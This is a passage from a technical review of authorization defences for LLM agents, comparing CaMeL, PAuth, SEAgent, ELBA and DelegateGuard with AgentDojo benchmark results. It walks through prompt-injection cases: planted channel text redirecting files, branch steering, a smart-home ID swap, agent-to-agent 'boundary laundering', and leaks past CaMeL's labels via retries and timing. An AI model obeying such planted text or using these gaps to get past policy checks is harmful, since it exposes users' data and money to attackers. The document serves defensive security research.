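MiniScope assumes one user who connects their own accounts, so it cannot give that person access they lack. If a shared agent uses a service account, the same permission prompt could go to the employee who wants the salaries, who would approve it. The prompt would have to go to someone with authority over the salary table.

PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), derives the permitted values as well. Each service receives the user's task and works out which calls to expect. If a user asks the agent to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account, and the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi but not $101. The services use signed records to verify where values such as the balance came from. This is more precise than ScopeGate's money ceiling. As Sharma and colleagues point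 out, a limit of $500 does not mean that an agent may pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100.

In the PAuth paper's tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 bad calls. However, it depends on the task being unambiguous and on a model at each service translating it correctly into the expected calls. A request to "let the team know about the delay" does not specify the recipients or the wording, so somebody would have to settle those details first.

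PAuth defends well against planted text, because an instruction in an email is not part of the user's task. It does much less about requests users make openly, such as an employee asking for everyone's salaries, because the task itself then requires a query to the salary table. Sharma and colleagues treat general access rules as a separate layer, and in a shared workspace that layer would still have to check whether the employee may see the salaries.

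## CaMeL: capabilities for agents that take instructions in plain language

People rarely give instructions as precise as the ones PAuth needs. Suppose Ana, a project manager, types "send the report to Sam" in a Slack channel. Hardy's customer would have handed over a capability for one particular file. Ana hands over a description, and the model has to choose:

- which file she means, if the folder holds a draft, a final version and last quarter's report;
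- which Sam, if one works for the company and another for a supplier;
- which right to use, since the agent could attach a copy, share a link that lets Sam edit the original, or post the file for the whole channel.

Capabilities were meant to spare a program these choices. When a request only describes a file, the model has to make them, and anything else it has read can affect what it chooses. Someone who cannot open the salary file may still be able to write a message that makes the model mistake that file for "the report". *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for agents that pass work to one another, notes this difference from classical capability systems, which did not receive data and instructions through the same natural-language channel.

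The interface can remove some of the choices. If Ana picks Sam from Slack's list of members and attaches the file, her message identifies both exactly. But people often turn to an agent because they don't want to look for the item themselves. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) describes a user who wants a to-do list updated from a colleague's latest email. The user would have to find that email before attaching it.

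### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL (the name comes from "capabilities for machine learning") leaves a model to interpret the request but limits what other people's text can do to the result. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind. It builds on Willison's proposal to divide an assistant between a model that can act and a model that reads untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

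1. A *planning model* receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It never sees the contents of an email, document or message. It writes the whole task as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It keeps the results in variables that the planning model cannot read.
3. When the program needs something from a piece of text, such as an address in an email, the interpreter gives the text to a *reading model*. This model has no tools and can only return a value in the form that the program specified.
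4. The interpreter attaches a *label* to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a *policy* for that tool examines the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call. The system can also ask the user to approve it.

Willison's original design had the two models but no labels. Planted text could not add a step to the plan, but it could corrupt a value the reading model returned, such as the address for an email. The CaMeL paper pointed out this flaw and added the labels and policies to fix it.

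CaMeL's developers call the labels capabilities, but they are not capabilities in Hardy's sense. They describe data that the program already has, and holding a labelled value does not by itself permit the program to do anything. They do resemble Hardy's references in that the models cannot forge them, because the interpreter keeps them.

In simplified form, let *S*(*v*) be the sources of a value *v* and *R*(*v*) the people who may read it. If the interpreter computes *v* from *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, then

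*S*(*v*) = *S*(*v*₁) ∪ … ∪ *S*(*v*ₙ) and *R*(*v*) = *R*(*v*₁) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*v*ₙ).

A policy for sending *v* to a person *p* can then require *p* ∈ *R*(*v*) and require *p*'s address to have only trusted sources. This is less restrictive than the rule that Willison and Bista discussed, which cuts all of an agent's rights once it has read a stranger's text. CaMeL's labels restrict only the calls that use something from that text.

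### Ana's request, step by step

Suppose Ana asks the agent to send Sam the report he requested in the launch channel. CaMeL could handle the request like this:

1. The planning model reads Ana's sentence and writes a program. The program reads the channel, gets the name of the report Sam wanted, fetches that file, looks Sam up in the staff directory and sends him the file.
2. The interpreter fetches the channel's messages. Their label gives the channel's members as both sources and permitted readers.
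3. The reading model goes through the messages and returns a file name. The name inherits the messages' label, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted.
4. The interpreter fetches the file, whose label lists the people with access to it.
5. The policy for sending files checks that Sam's address came from the directory and that Sam may read the file. Both are true, so the interpreter sends it.

Suppose another member has planted text in the channel to get a copy of the file sent outside the company. The planning model never reads the channel, so the text can't add a step to the program. It might still cause the reading model to return the name of the salary file. Ana can open that file, so the interpreter fetches it, but a policy check outside the model blocks sending it to Sam, who is not one of its permitted readers.

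If the planning model had decided to take Sam's address from the channel too, the address would have come from an untrusted source, and the policy would have refused the call or asked Ana to approve the address. The policy would have done the same even if Sam himself had posted his correct address.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, an earlier benchmark by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024). It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel agency, with 97 tasks across them. Each security test pairs a task with an attacker's goal and puts the attacker's text somewhere the agent is likely to read it. The first version had 629 such pairs. Ordinary code then inspects the simulated accounts to determine whether the agent completed the task and whether the attacker succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as the judge because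 the planted text might fool it too.

The Slack part has 21 tasks and five attacker goals, which makes 105 pairs. In one task, a user asks the agent to invite a new colleague whose email address is on her website. One of the attacker's goals is to send another member a phishing link.

In CaMeL's published results, which *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) repeats, GPT-4o with CaMeL completed 53.6% of ordinary tasks and no attacks succeeded. In that paper's own run without any defence, GPT-4o completed 83.0% of tasks and 57.7% of attacks succeeded. CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67%, which comes from an early version of the CaMeL paper.

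Later reruns separate the drawbacks of planning in advance from those of the policies. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, ran the Slack tasks with four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran each of the 16 banking tasks three times. *Kairos* (2026) reports results for all four parts with the policies on.

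| Test | Tasks | Completed, policies off | Completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, four models | Slack | 13 to 17 of 21 | 4 to 6 of 21 |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Banking | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5 | Banking | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| *Kairos*, two models | All four parts | – | 38% and 40% |

The policies therefore prevent about half of the banking tasks and more than half of the Slack tasks that CaMeL would otherwise complete. In *Kairos*, CaMeL completed 39% of the Slack tests under attack with one model and 20% with the other. Attacks succeeded in 1% and 0% of those tests, respectively. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's released code and found that the adapted version stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

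All these groups were promoting their own designs, so none had much reason to tune CaMeL carefully. Still, they found much the same loss of completed tasks. The Slack task with the new colleague may explain why the loss is so large there. Her address comes from a web page, so a policy that requires a trusted address blocks the invitation. In an office, a person could approve the address, but an automated benchmark has no one to do so and probably records many such cases as failures.

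The security results are less informative than they look. All four models that Zhou and colleagues tested resisted all 105 Slack attacks even with the policies off. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also stopped every attack on GPT-4o by having another model remove suspicious instructions from tool results, and the agent still completed 74% of its tasks. They concluded that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. Such a filter may fail against a new attack, yet it could score the same zero on AgentDojo as a design that rules out a whole class of attacks. Willison's main argument for CaMeL is that its design does rule out a whole class.

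Garby and colleagues better show what each part of CaMeL contributes by sorting the 144 banking pairs by whether the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a program for the user's task. In 97 pairs it does, so planning before reading should stop the attack without any policy. The other 47 are harder to defend against because the attacker can use a call that the program already contains. With the policies off, attacks succeeded in 3 of 141 runs on these pairs with MiMo-v2.5 and in none with GPT-5.2. With the policies on, no attacks succeeded with either model.

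### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

The planning model writes the program before any data has been read, so unlike an ordinary agent, it can't look at a tool's output first and has to anticipate what the output will look like. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add a description of every tool's output format to get reasonable results. Writing these descriptions is a modest job that a developer does once per tool.

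Some tasks cannot be planned in advance. An agent that handles support tickets, for example, cannot know which steps a ticket needs until it has read the ticket. AgentDojo has a task like this, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. In Garby and colleagues' tests without policies, the planning model twice wrote a program with a branch for every tool and let the file determine which branches ran. This satisfied the rule that the plan comes first, but it let the file's author use every tool, and both attacks succeeded.

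Less extreme programs have the same weakness. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the design for agents that operate a screen, calls it *branch steering*. The attacker cannot add a branch but can change what the agent sees, for example with a fake button. The program then takes a harmful branch that the planning model wrote for another situation. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes specifying in advance what each branch may do, such as which websites it may contact. This limits the damage, though the attacker can still choose among the permitted branches.

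### Wrong values in permitted actions

In Ana's example, the planted text could make the reading model return the name of an outdated report that Sam is allowed to read. The policy check would pass, and Sam would get the wrong figures. No confidential data would leak, but if Sam orders stock using those figures, the attacker may have achieved what they wanted.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a more serious case in a simulated smart home. The owner asked a CaMeL agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. Planted text in the message replaced the ID, so the agent gave the attacker access. The agent's program was correct, and its steps ran in the right order. A policy requiring a trusted source for the ID would have stopped the attack, but it would also have blocked the legitimate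 request, because the daughter's real ID came from the same message.

CaMeL's developers met a related case in their own evaluation. According to Garby and colleagues, AgentDojo counted two attacks as successful. In one, the user told the agent to make whatever payment a document specified, and an attacker had changed the document. The developers replied that this was outside the threats CaMeL addresses, which seems fair, since the user had told the agent to follow the document. The other was a false alarm, in which the agent quoted a hotel review and AgentDojo mistook the quoted words for a successful attack.

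Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, add that a planted instruction can remain in a summary and mislead the person who reads it. CaMeL applies its policies to tool inputs and has no comparable check for text shown to users.

### Leaks past the labels

Labels protect data only if the interpreter updates them correctly. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL relabels a variable when the program changes it, but not when the program skips the change. If a secret determines whether the change happens, the unchanged variable can reveal something about the secret while still being labeled public. They also found that inserting an untrusted value into longer text could make CaMeL treat it as trusted, which matters for an agent that often composes messages.

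CaMeL can also leak data through its retry code, which runs outside the interpreter and does not track labels. When a program fails, this code has the planning model try again. Whether a policy blocked an attempt may depend on a secret, so each retry can reveal another bit of it. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this leak and reduce it by censoring the error information that the planning model receives. Tallam and Miller list similar signals, such as how long a program runs or how often it repeats a harmless request.

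An attacker can exploit most of these leaks only if the planning model writes a program with a particular structure. The model is unlikely to write such a program for an honest user, so the risk seems small in a personal assistant. It is larger in a workplace where the person making the request may be the attacker.

CaMeL's developers called a formal treatment of its security a "crucial direction" for further work. Garby and colleagues supplied one for their own system. They designed a small programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that untrusted or secret inputs cannot influence protected outputs except through an explicit override. The proof does not cover timing or whether a program finishes. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 36 of the 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. This is partly because its planning model can use the override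 to declare in advance that the task needs certain untrusted data. Attacks succeeded in only 2 of the 1,296 runs that faced one, and in both the user had told the agent to pay what a file requested.

### Writing policies and approving exceptions

Someone has to write a policy for each tool. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users must "codify and specify security policies and maintain them", and warns, as MiniScope's designers do, that people may end up approving everything. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is uneasy about any design in which ordinary users have to think about policies, and hopes for good defaults.

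Tallam and Miller expect companies with hundreds of tools to end up with inconsistent and duplicated policies. They suggest keeping shared rules in one place and sorting actions by risk. Reading open data would need only a basic check. Moving a file within the user's own space would need a quick confirmation if untrusted data was involved. Sending an external email or making a payment would need full checks and stronger approval. This would reduce the number of prompts, but it would not help with those that remain if the person answering cannot tell a changed address from a real one.

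CaMeL can also discover a problem too late, after it has already run half the program. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of every path the program could take, then tests rules such as

**AG**(call_send_direct_msg → recipient_trusted),

which means that at every point on every path, a direct message must have a recipient from a trusted source. A program that reads a channel, has the reading model find Bob's address there and writes to that address would break this rule. CaMeLoT then describes the offending path to the planning model, which can try another program, perhaps one that looks Bob up in the staff directory. A better program might spare Bob's colleague an approval prompt. The check cannot cover everything, because the permitted readers of a file may be unknown until the program fetches it,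 so CaMeL's ordinary policies still run afterwards.

### One trusted user

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. A personal assistant has one user, so it is clear which text is the request. In a channel, Priya might tag the agent and write "do what Devon suggested". If the host program gives the planning model only Priya's message, the model lacks the information it needs to write a plan. If the host program passes on the whole thread, everyone's messages can influence the program the model writes, and trusted text is no longer separated from untrusted text. The host program would need to identify which members may direct the agent and pass on only their messages.

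Open requests are harder to defend against, because the attacker is the trusted user. As with PAuth, the employee's request for everyone's salaries calls for a query to the salary table, so keeping the two models apart does not help. Tallam and Miller propose screening the user's message for suspicious phrases and links, but this would not catch a polite question.

CaMeL's labels could do better. If the database tool labelled the salary rows as readable only by the personnel department, a policy could refuse to show them to the employee. For an answer *v* in a channel with members *m*₁ to *m*ₙ, the policy would require

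{*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ} ⊆ *R*(*v*).

This is close to Kolhe's proposal for shared channels, but it applies to each answer instead of to everything the agent can open. The label would also stay attached if a model summarised or reworded the rows, whereas rewording would defeat a filter that searches for exact strings, like the one in Harness-MU. Accurate labels are hard to get because the tool has to find out who may read each record, and a database that receives only the agent's service account credentials will not supply that information automatically. Every AgentDojo test has one honest user, so its results do not show how well this would work.

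### SEAgent: rules about the flow between tools

Ji and colleagues take a different approach in SEAgent, published in January 2026. It is a form of *mandatory access control*, in which individual users and programs cannot override a central set of rules. SEAgent lets the agent decide its next step after reading something. While the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of which tools, databases and other agents have passed information to one another. Before each tool call, it checks the graph against its rules.

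The rules refer to labels on the tools, such as whether a tool reads from outside, whether anyone has vetted its content, and how sensitive its effects are. One rule blocks a call if information from an unvetted outside source has reached the agent and the call would write or run something of at least moderate sensitivity. Others protect against poisoned databases, untrusted agents and the emailing of sensitive personal data. A rule can block a call, allow it or ask the user. SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches.

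On AgentDojo, SEAgent reduced the share of successful attacks to zero in all four parts:

| Part | No defence | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Slack | 84.1% | 0% |
| Banking | 51.4% | 0% |
| Workspace | 26.5% | 0% |
| Travel | 10.4% | 0% |

Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on a different benchmark, API-Bank, where SEAgent's average score was 68.3%, against 73.0% for an unprotected agent. Because API-Bank's tasks may rarely combine outside content with sensitive actions, this result is not safe evidence that SEAgent loses far less usefulness than CaMeL, as it appears to. AgentDojo's Slack tasks often do combine them, so SEAgent's completion rate on those tasks would be better evidence.

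SEAgent's two false alarms on a version of API-Bank show that its labels can be too coarse. In both, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. SEAgent blocked the second call because it came after the lookup. CaMeL tracks individual values, so it could have allowed the call if it contained nothing from Wikipedia. Ji and colleagues would fix the problem by marking Wikipedia as trusted, even though anyone can edit it.

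Ji and colleagues also address confused deputies by name. They present a single case study, in which an untrusted browser agent asks a trusted agent to unlock a door, and SEAgent blocks the call because the request started with an untrusted agent. The rules as described can refer to agents, tools and databases but not to users, so they cannot let the personnel department read the salary table while refusing the employee. The definition of an attack also excludes the employee's query, because an action counts as *privilege escalation* only if it goes beyond the minimum needed for the user's request.

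When there are several users, SEAgent keeps each person's history separate. Ji and colleagues argue that this is enough to stop one user from influencing another's session, but they did not test that claim. Separating histories would also prevent an agent in a Slack thread from seeing the conversation it is supposed to help with.

### Capabilities in Hardy's sense

ELBA, a system by Zhou and colleagues, comes closest to what Hardy had in mind. Its model also writes programs, but in a language that cannot express certain actions. To open a file, the program needs a value that stands for a folder and carries the right to use it. The model cannot make such a value from text. If it writes the path of a confidential file, the system rejects the program before running it. A program can narrow its access from a folder to one file, or pass the narrower access to another agent, but cannot widen its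 access.

This removes part of the problem with Ana's request. If the host program gives the agent access only to the launch folder, no misleading description can lead it to the salary file. The model still has to choose which file in the folder is "the report", which is the kind of choice capabilities were meant to remove, but it now chooses among far fewer files. Somebody also has to decide, before the model starts work, that Ana's request calls for the launch folder.

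ELBA also drops CaMeL's requirement to plan everything in advance. An agent may read untrusted text and then call tools, but its rights fall to those of the text's source. With these policies on, ELBA completed about twice as many Slack tasks as CaMeL. Since the models resisted AgentDojo's attacks anyway, Zhou and colleagues ran a harsher test in which they forced any part of the agent that read planted text to obey it. Up to 42% of attacks succeeded without the policies. With them, all 735 failed for each of the four models, but the agents completed only 40% to 48% of their tasks. Because this test assumes that the model has failed, it is a better test of the protection outside the model than AgentDojo's standard attacks are.

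### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several CaMeL agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a coordinating agent, an agent that queries a database and an agent that sends Slack messages and emails. A user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. Someone had planted text in the database. The database agent and the coordinator correctly treated the database's contents as data. The coordinator then put the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent, whose planning model treated the whole instruction as a trusted request. The messaging agent sent Julie the summary and also emailed it to an outsider.

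The messaging agent had permission to send email, and it used that permission on behalf of whoever had written the text in the database. Nothing checked whether its instruction contained material from a tool. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*. They prove that in any system with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some request exists for which that data can change the plan. The proof assumes only that agents can use their tools freely and put one tool's result into the next call.

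The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent one input for the instruction and another for data, which the receiving planning model cannot see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains something from a tool's output, and data keeps its labels as it passes from one agent to the next. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of tests without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. These figures are averages over five models. The newest models contributed little to the 12.9%, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence.

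On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial tasks for several agents, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and the extra separation in multi-CaMeL lowered it by only another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points, so the loss from planning in advance may keep shrinking as models improve. But Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests without security policies. A company that wanted multi-CaMeL to enforce who may read what would have to add them, and in the single-agent tests the policies accounted for much of the drop in completed tasks.

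## DelegateGuard: narrowing authority as agents pass work on

Multi-CaMeL controls which text the next agent treats as an instruction, but not what that agent may do. An agent with the right to send email keeps that right whatever task it receives. Under *least-authority delegation*, a person or agent handing over work would pass on only the rights that the next step needs, for a stated purpose and a limited time, and whoever granted those rights could take them back. A *delegation chain* is the series of people, agents and services through which authority for a task passes.

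### How a summary becomes a payment

In the invoice example from Surapani and colleagues, a stranger's email turned a request for a summary into a payment. The limit on the task disappeared when one agent passed work to another:

| Step | Limit on the task |
|---|---|
| The user asks the first agent for a summary | Read only |
| The first agent reads the stranger's email | Read only |
| The first agent passes the payment request to a finance agent | Lost, because the hand-over does not mention it |
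| The finance agent calls the payment service with its own valid credential | None |

Neither agent gained a new permission. The finance agent could already make payments, presumably because the company wanted it to. The first agent had only read permission, but it could cause a payment by passing the request to an agent with more permissions, much as the ServiceNow agents did when they called one another.

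A "read only" note in the hand-over might not have helped, since the finance agent's model could fail to follow it and the payment service would never receive it. The limit has to reach the payment service, or a check in front of it, in a form that ordinary code can enforce.

Commercial platforms have the same gap. Surapani and colleagues examined the documentation for Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud service for building agents, and found that when one agent calls another, it uses permissions the company assigned in advance, not a narrower version of what the user delegated for the task.

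### What existing standards carry

According to *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an OAuth access token should name the agent in one field and the person it acts for in another, alongside the permitted scopes. The payment service can then check both parties' rights.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) sets out the standard way for a service passing work on to swap its token for one suited to the next service. The new token can have fewer scopes and a short life (one example lasts a minute), but the standard doesn't require it to be narrower. The exchange can use *impersonation*, where the next service sees only the user, or *delegation*, where the token names both the user and the agent acting for them. A delegation token can also list the earlier agents in the chain.

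The standard requires services to base access decisions on the token's main contents and the current actor, and to treat the earlier actors in that list as "informational only". The payment service could log that the request came through a mail-reading agent, but it could not refuse the payment for that reason. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old and new tokens, so cancelling the old one does not necessarily cancel the new one.

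Several newer proposals would improve the record. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes common rules for preserving and verifying the chain, and *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe it in different kinds of token. Better records would be useful because, in a survey cited by Surapani and colleagues, only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems.

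But a perfect record would not have stopped the payment. The user did instruct the first agent, and that agent did call the finance agent. The record leaves out the reason for the call, which was that the user wanted a summary.

Some standards come closer to including the reason for a request. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, can describe a specific transaction instead of a broad scope. *Transaction tokens*, still a draft, fix details such as the amount so that nobody can change them as the request moves between a company's internal services. Both depend on someone supplying the right details, so if the finance agent requests a token for the stranger's invoice, the token will describe the wrong payment.

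Kasselman and colleagues call the user's task the agent's "mission" and note that it is usually stated in ordinary language. Their document leaves out of scope how to translate a mission into permissions. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, had adopted the document by September 2026. *AAuth Mission* (Hardt, 2026) would make the mission part of the check. The agent would propose what it intends to do, a separate authority would approve the proposal, and every later authorization would be judged against it. This is an early draft, but it would let services compare a payment with the approved proposal.

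### How DelegateGuard narrows a grant

*DelegateGuard* also makes the purpose part of the check. A *monitor*, which is ordinary code outside the models, keeps a table of capabilities. Each capability is an unforgeable identifier tied to a *grant*, which specifies:

- the agent that holds it;
- the purpose;
- the kinds of data the agent may handle;
- the permitted operations;
- the permitted destinations;
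- how many further times agents may delegate the work;
- whether someone has revoked it.

In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the main agent passes the formatting to a second agent:

| | Main agent | Formatting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarise the contract | Format the summary |
| Data | Confidential contract text | Confidential contract text |
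| Operations | Read, transform, send, delegate | Transform, send |
| Destinations | The user and internal systems | The user |

The process has four steps:

1. A trusted component called the *adapter* turns the user's request into the first grant.
2. When the main agent delegates, the monitor compares the new grant with the old one. Writing *L* for the kinds of data, *O* for the operations, *S* for the destinations and *d* for the remaining number of delegations, it requires

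   *L*₂ ⊆ *L*₁, *O*₂ ⊆ *O*₁, *S*₂ ⊆ *S*₁ and *d*₂ < *d*₁.

The new purpose must also be the same as the old one or a part of it.
3. Before an agent acts, the monitor checks that the agent holds the capability and that the purpose, data, operation and destination all fall within the grant. It also checks that nobody has revoked this capability or any earlier one in the chain.
4. Revoking a capability also revokes every capability that agents have derived from it.

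In the invoice example, a grant for a summary would not include the right to make payments, so the first agent could not pass that right on. The monitor would refuse the payment even if both models followed the stranger's email. This works only if the finance agent cannot reach the payment service some other way, such as with its own credential.

DelegateGuard's capabilities are closer to Hardy's than CaMeL's labels are, because an agent cannot act without one. However, Hardy's capability identified one file, while a DelegateGuard grant lists kinds of data, so a grant for "confidential contract text" does not by itself distinguish one contract from another.

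### What DelegateGuard stopped

The paper tests DelegateGuard on five workplace tasks: sorting email, scheduling meetings, summarising contracts, reviewing code and writing customer notes. Each task needs a second agent and has one legitimate destination. Each attack plants text in a tool's output, in shared memory or in a message from another agent. The aim is to send data elsewhere, give another agent wider rights, or make an agent act after someone has cancelled its task. Combining the five tasks with the three places for planted text and the three aims gives 45 attacks, each paired with a legitimate version of the task.

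DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 legitimate actions. As the paper acknowledges, this mainly confirms that the code follows its own rules, because every attack asked for something outside the grant. The same is true of a check on 517,401 real emails from the energy company Enron. DelegateGuard allowed every message to go to the user and stopped every attempt to send one to an outside address. It never examined the text of the emails, so the check shows that it can handle that many messages, but not that it can recognise a sensitive one.

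Of two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of the 45 attacks and Llama-3.2-3B in 44. The monitor blocked every proposal. Current frontier models would probably resist more often, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests even without a defence.

Longer conversations between agents exposed a weakness in DelegateGuard. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without it and in 9 with it. Those 9 were all of the attacked code reviews, and none of the other four tasks leaked. The reviewing agent was supposed to post its comments in a repository that outsiders could read, so it could include details of a secret security flaw in a permitted comment. All 45 legitimate runs finished with DelegateGuard in place.

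A further test used 26 attacks, most of which tried to stay within the agent's permissions, and compared DelegateGuard with three other defences:

| Defence | Attacks that leaked data | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 26 | 0 of 5 |
| List of permitted destinations | 3 of 26 | 0 of 5 |
| Labels that limit where data may go | 3 of 26 | 0 of 5 |
| Filter that searches outgoing text for the secret | 0 of 26 | 4 of 5 |
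| DelegateGuard | 3 of 26 | 0 of 5 |

By this measure, DelegateGuard did no better than a simple list of destinations. Its advantage lies in failures that such a list cannot express. In five further cases, an agent tried to finish its work after the user had cancelled the task. In another five, it sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. The list allowed all ten and DelegateGuard refused them all. The paper summarises which defence covers which failure:

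| Failure | List of destinations | Data labels | DelegateGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending data to a destination outside the grant | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Giving another agent wider rights | Misses | Misses | Stops |
| Acting after the task is cancelled | Misses | Misses | Stops |
| Sending the wrong data to a permitted destination | Misses | Misses | Stops |
| Leaking data through a permitted public destination | Misses | Misses | Misses |

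The fourth row is a slightly unfair test of data labels, which are normally used to keep certain data from reaching certain destinations. The paper tested a simplified version, and a system with more detailed labels, such as CaMeL, might do better.

The last row reflects a limit of the whole approach, which the paper proves. If a monitor ignores the content and amount of what an agent sends, and it allows a harmless comment at a public destination, it must also allow a comment containing a secret when the agent, purpose, operation, destination and data label are the same. Public destinations therefore need a second check that reads the content. The content filter in the comparison leaked nothing, but it blocked four of the five legitimate tasks because they involved sending confidential text to people allowed to have it.

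### What agent frameworks leave to developers

DelegateGuard is a prototype, and developers who use common frameworks get little of this protection by default. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) sets out eight requirements for systems in which agents delegate to one another. Authority must be traceable to a person and must never widen at a hand-over. Credentials must work only for their intended holder, expire quickly and allow automatic key replacement. The system must also support revocation, keep a reliable log, and make access decisions outside the model.

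LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three frameworks for building agents, met none of the eight by default. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) fully met one, short-lived credentials, and partly met five. It had no way to narrow authority from one agent to the next. Dantuluri and Sundi tested LangGraph by running a scripted agent and assessed the others by reading their code or specification. As in Mellafe Zuvic's audit, the frameworks leave developers to add the missing protections, and developers often do not. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools without authentication.

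The researchers also built a small program, a *broker*, that issues a new token at each hand-over. The token is narrower than the last, expires soon and works only for the agent that receives it. In 2,000 simulated scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised agent could perform all 8,100 when agents shared one broad token, but an average of 1.5 with the broker. That average depends on how small the researchers made the tasks. It matters more that what a compromised agent could do with the broker depended only on its task and would not grow as the company connected more systems.

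Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a related product, and they have not yet tested the broker with a live model. They report that it blocks confused deputy attacks, but it does so only when the attacker wants the agent to do something outside its grant. An attacker could still trick an agent that has permission to pay suppliers into paying the wrong one.

### Holding a token and continuing a request

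An agent that holds several narrow tokens can still become a confused deputy. Suppose the finance agent works for Ana, who may only read invoices, and for the finance director, who has authorised some payments, and holds a valid token from each. If text planted in an invoice prompts the agent to attempt a payment during Ana's task, the agent could present the director's token. The payment service would accept it because the token is genuine and the agent is its rightful holder.

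Gallo argues that proving possession of a token does not settle whether its use continues the request that caused it. The proposed remedy, *Proof-of-Continuity*, requires evidence linking each step to the one before. If *C*₀ is the authority that the person gave at the start and *C*ᵢ is what remains at step *i*, then

*C*₀ ⊇ *C*₁ ⊇ … ⊇ *C*ₙ.

Ana's *C*₀ contains no payments, so no later step in her task may make one, whatever other tokens the agent holds.

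Gallo proves that a system cannot have all of the following:

- checks that ignore which request led to an action;
- agents that hold authority from elsewhere as well as from the request;
- complete protection against confused deputies.

Ana's task and the director's could lead to the same payment, which the system should refuse in one case and allow in the other. A check that ignores the request must give the same result in both cases. An agent that serves a whole channel will almost always hold authority from several sources, so its checks must depend on the request.

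*C*₀ covers what a person may *cause* as well as what they may do directly. An employee who is entitled to have a locked account reopened can have a helpdesk agent reopen it, even if the employee has no right to reopen accounts. A check that only compared the employee's rights with the agent's would forbid this useful delegation.

DelegateGuard provides part of this continuity, since each capability has a recorded chain back to the first grant. But its rules do not appear to establish which request caused an action. The agent presents a capability and states a purpose, so a finance agent with one capability from Ana and another from the director could apparently still present the wrong one. Running a separate copy of the agent for each task would prevent this if the copies could not use each other's capabilities.

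Gallo does not specify how to produce the evidence that links the steps. A host program can supply it fairly easily if each request has its own session. If several people direct one agent in the same thread, the host program would have to work out whose message led to a call, and Siu and colleagues found that this question may have no perfect answer.

### Turning a request into a grant

All these designs start from a correct first grant, which someone or something has to write. DelegateGuard's prototype uses templates for its five tasks. The paper suggests that real systems would combine templates with company policy and confirmation from the user, especially for new outside destinations.

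Mistakes at this stage can undo most of the protection. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside destination to the grant, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, although the monitor worked as before. The other 15 failed because they used revoked authority. Some mistakes were safer but inconvenient. For example, leaving out the permission to send blocked all 45 legitimate actions.

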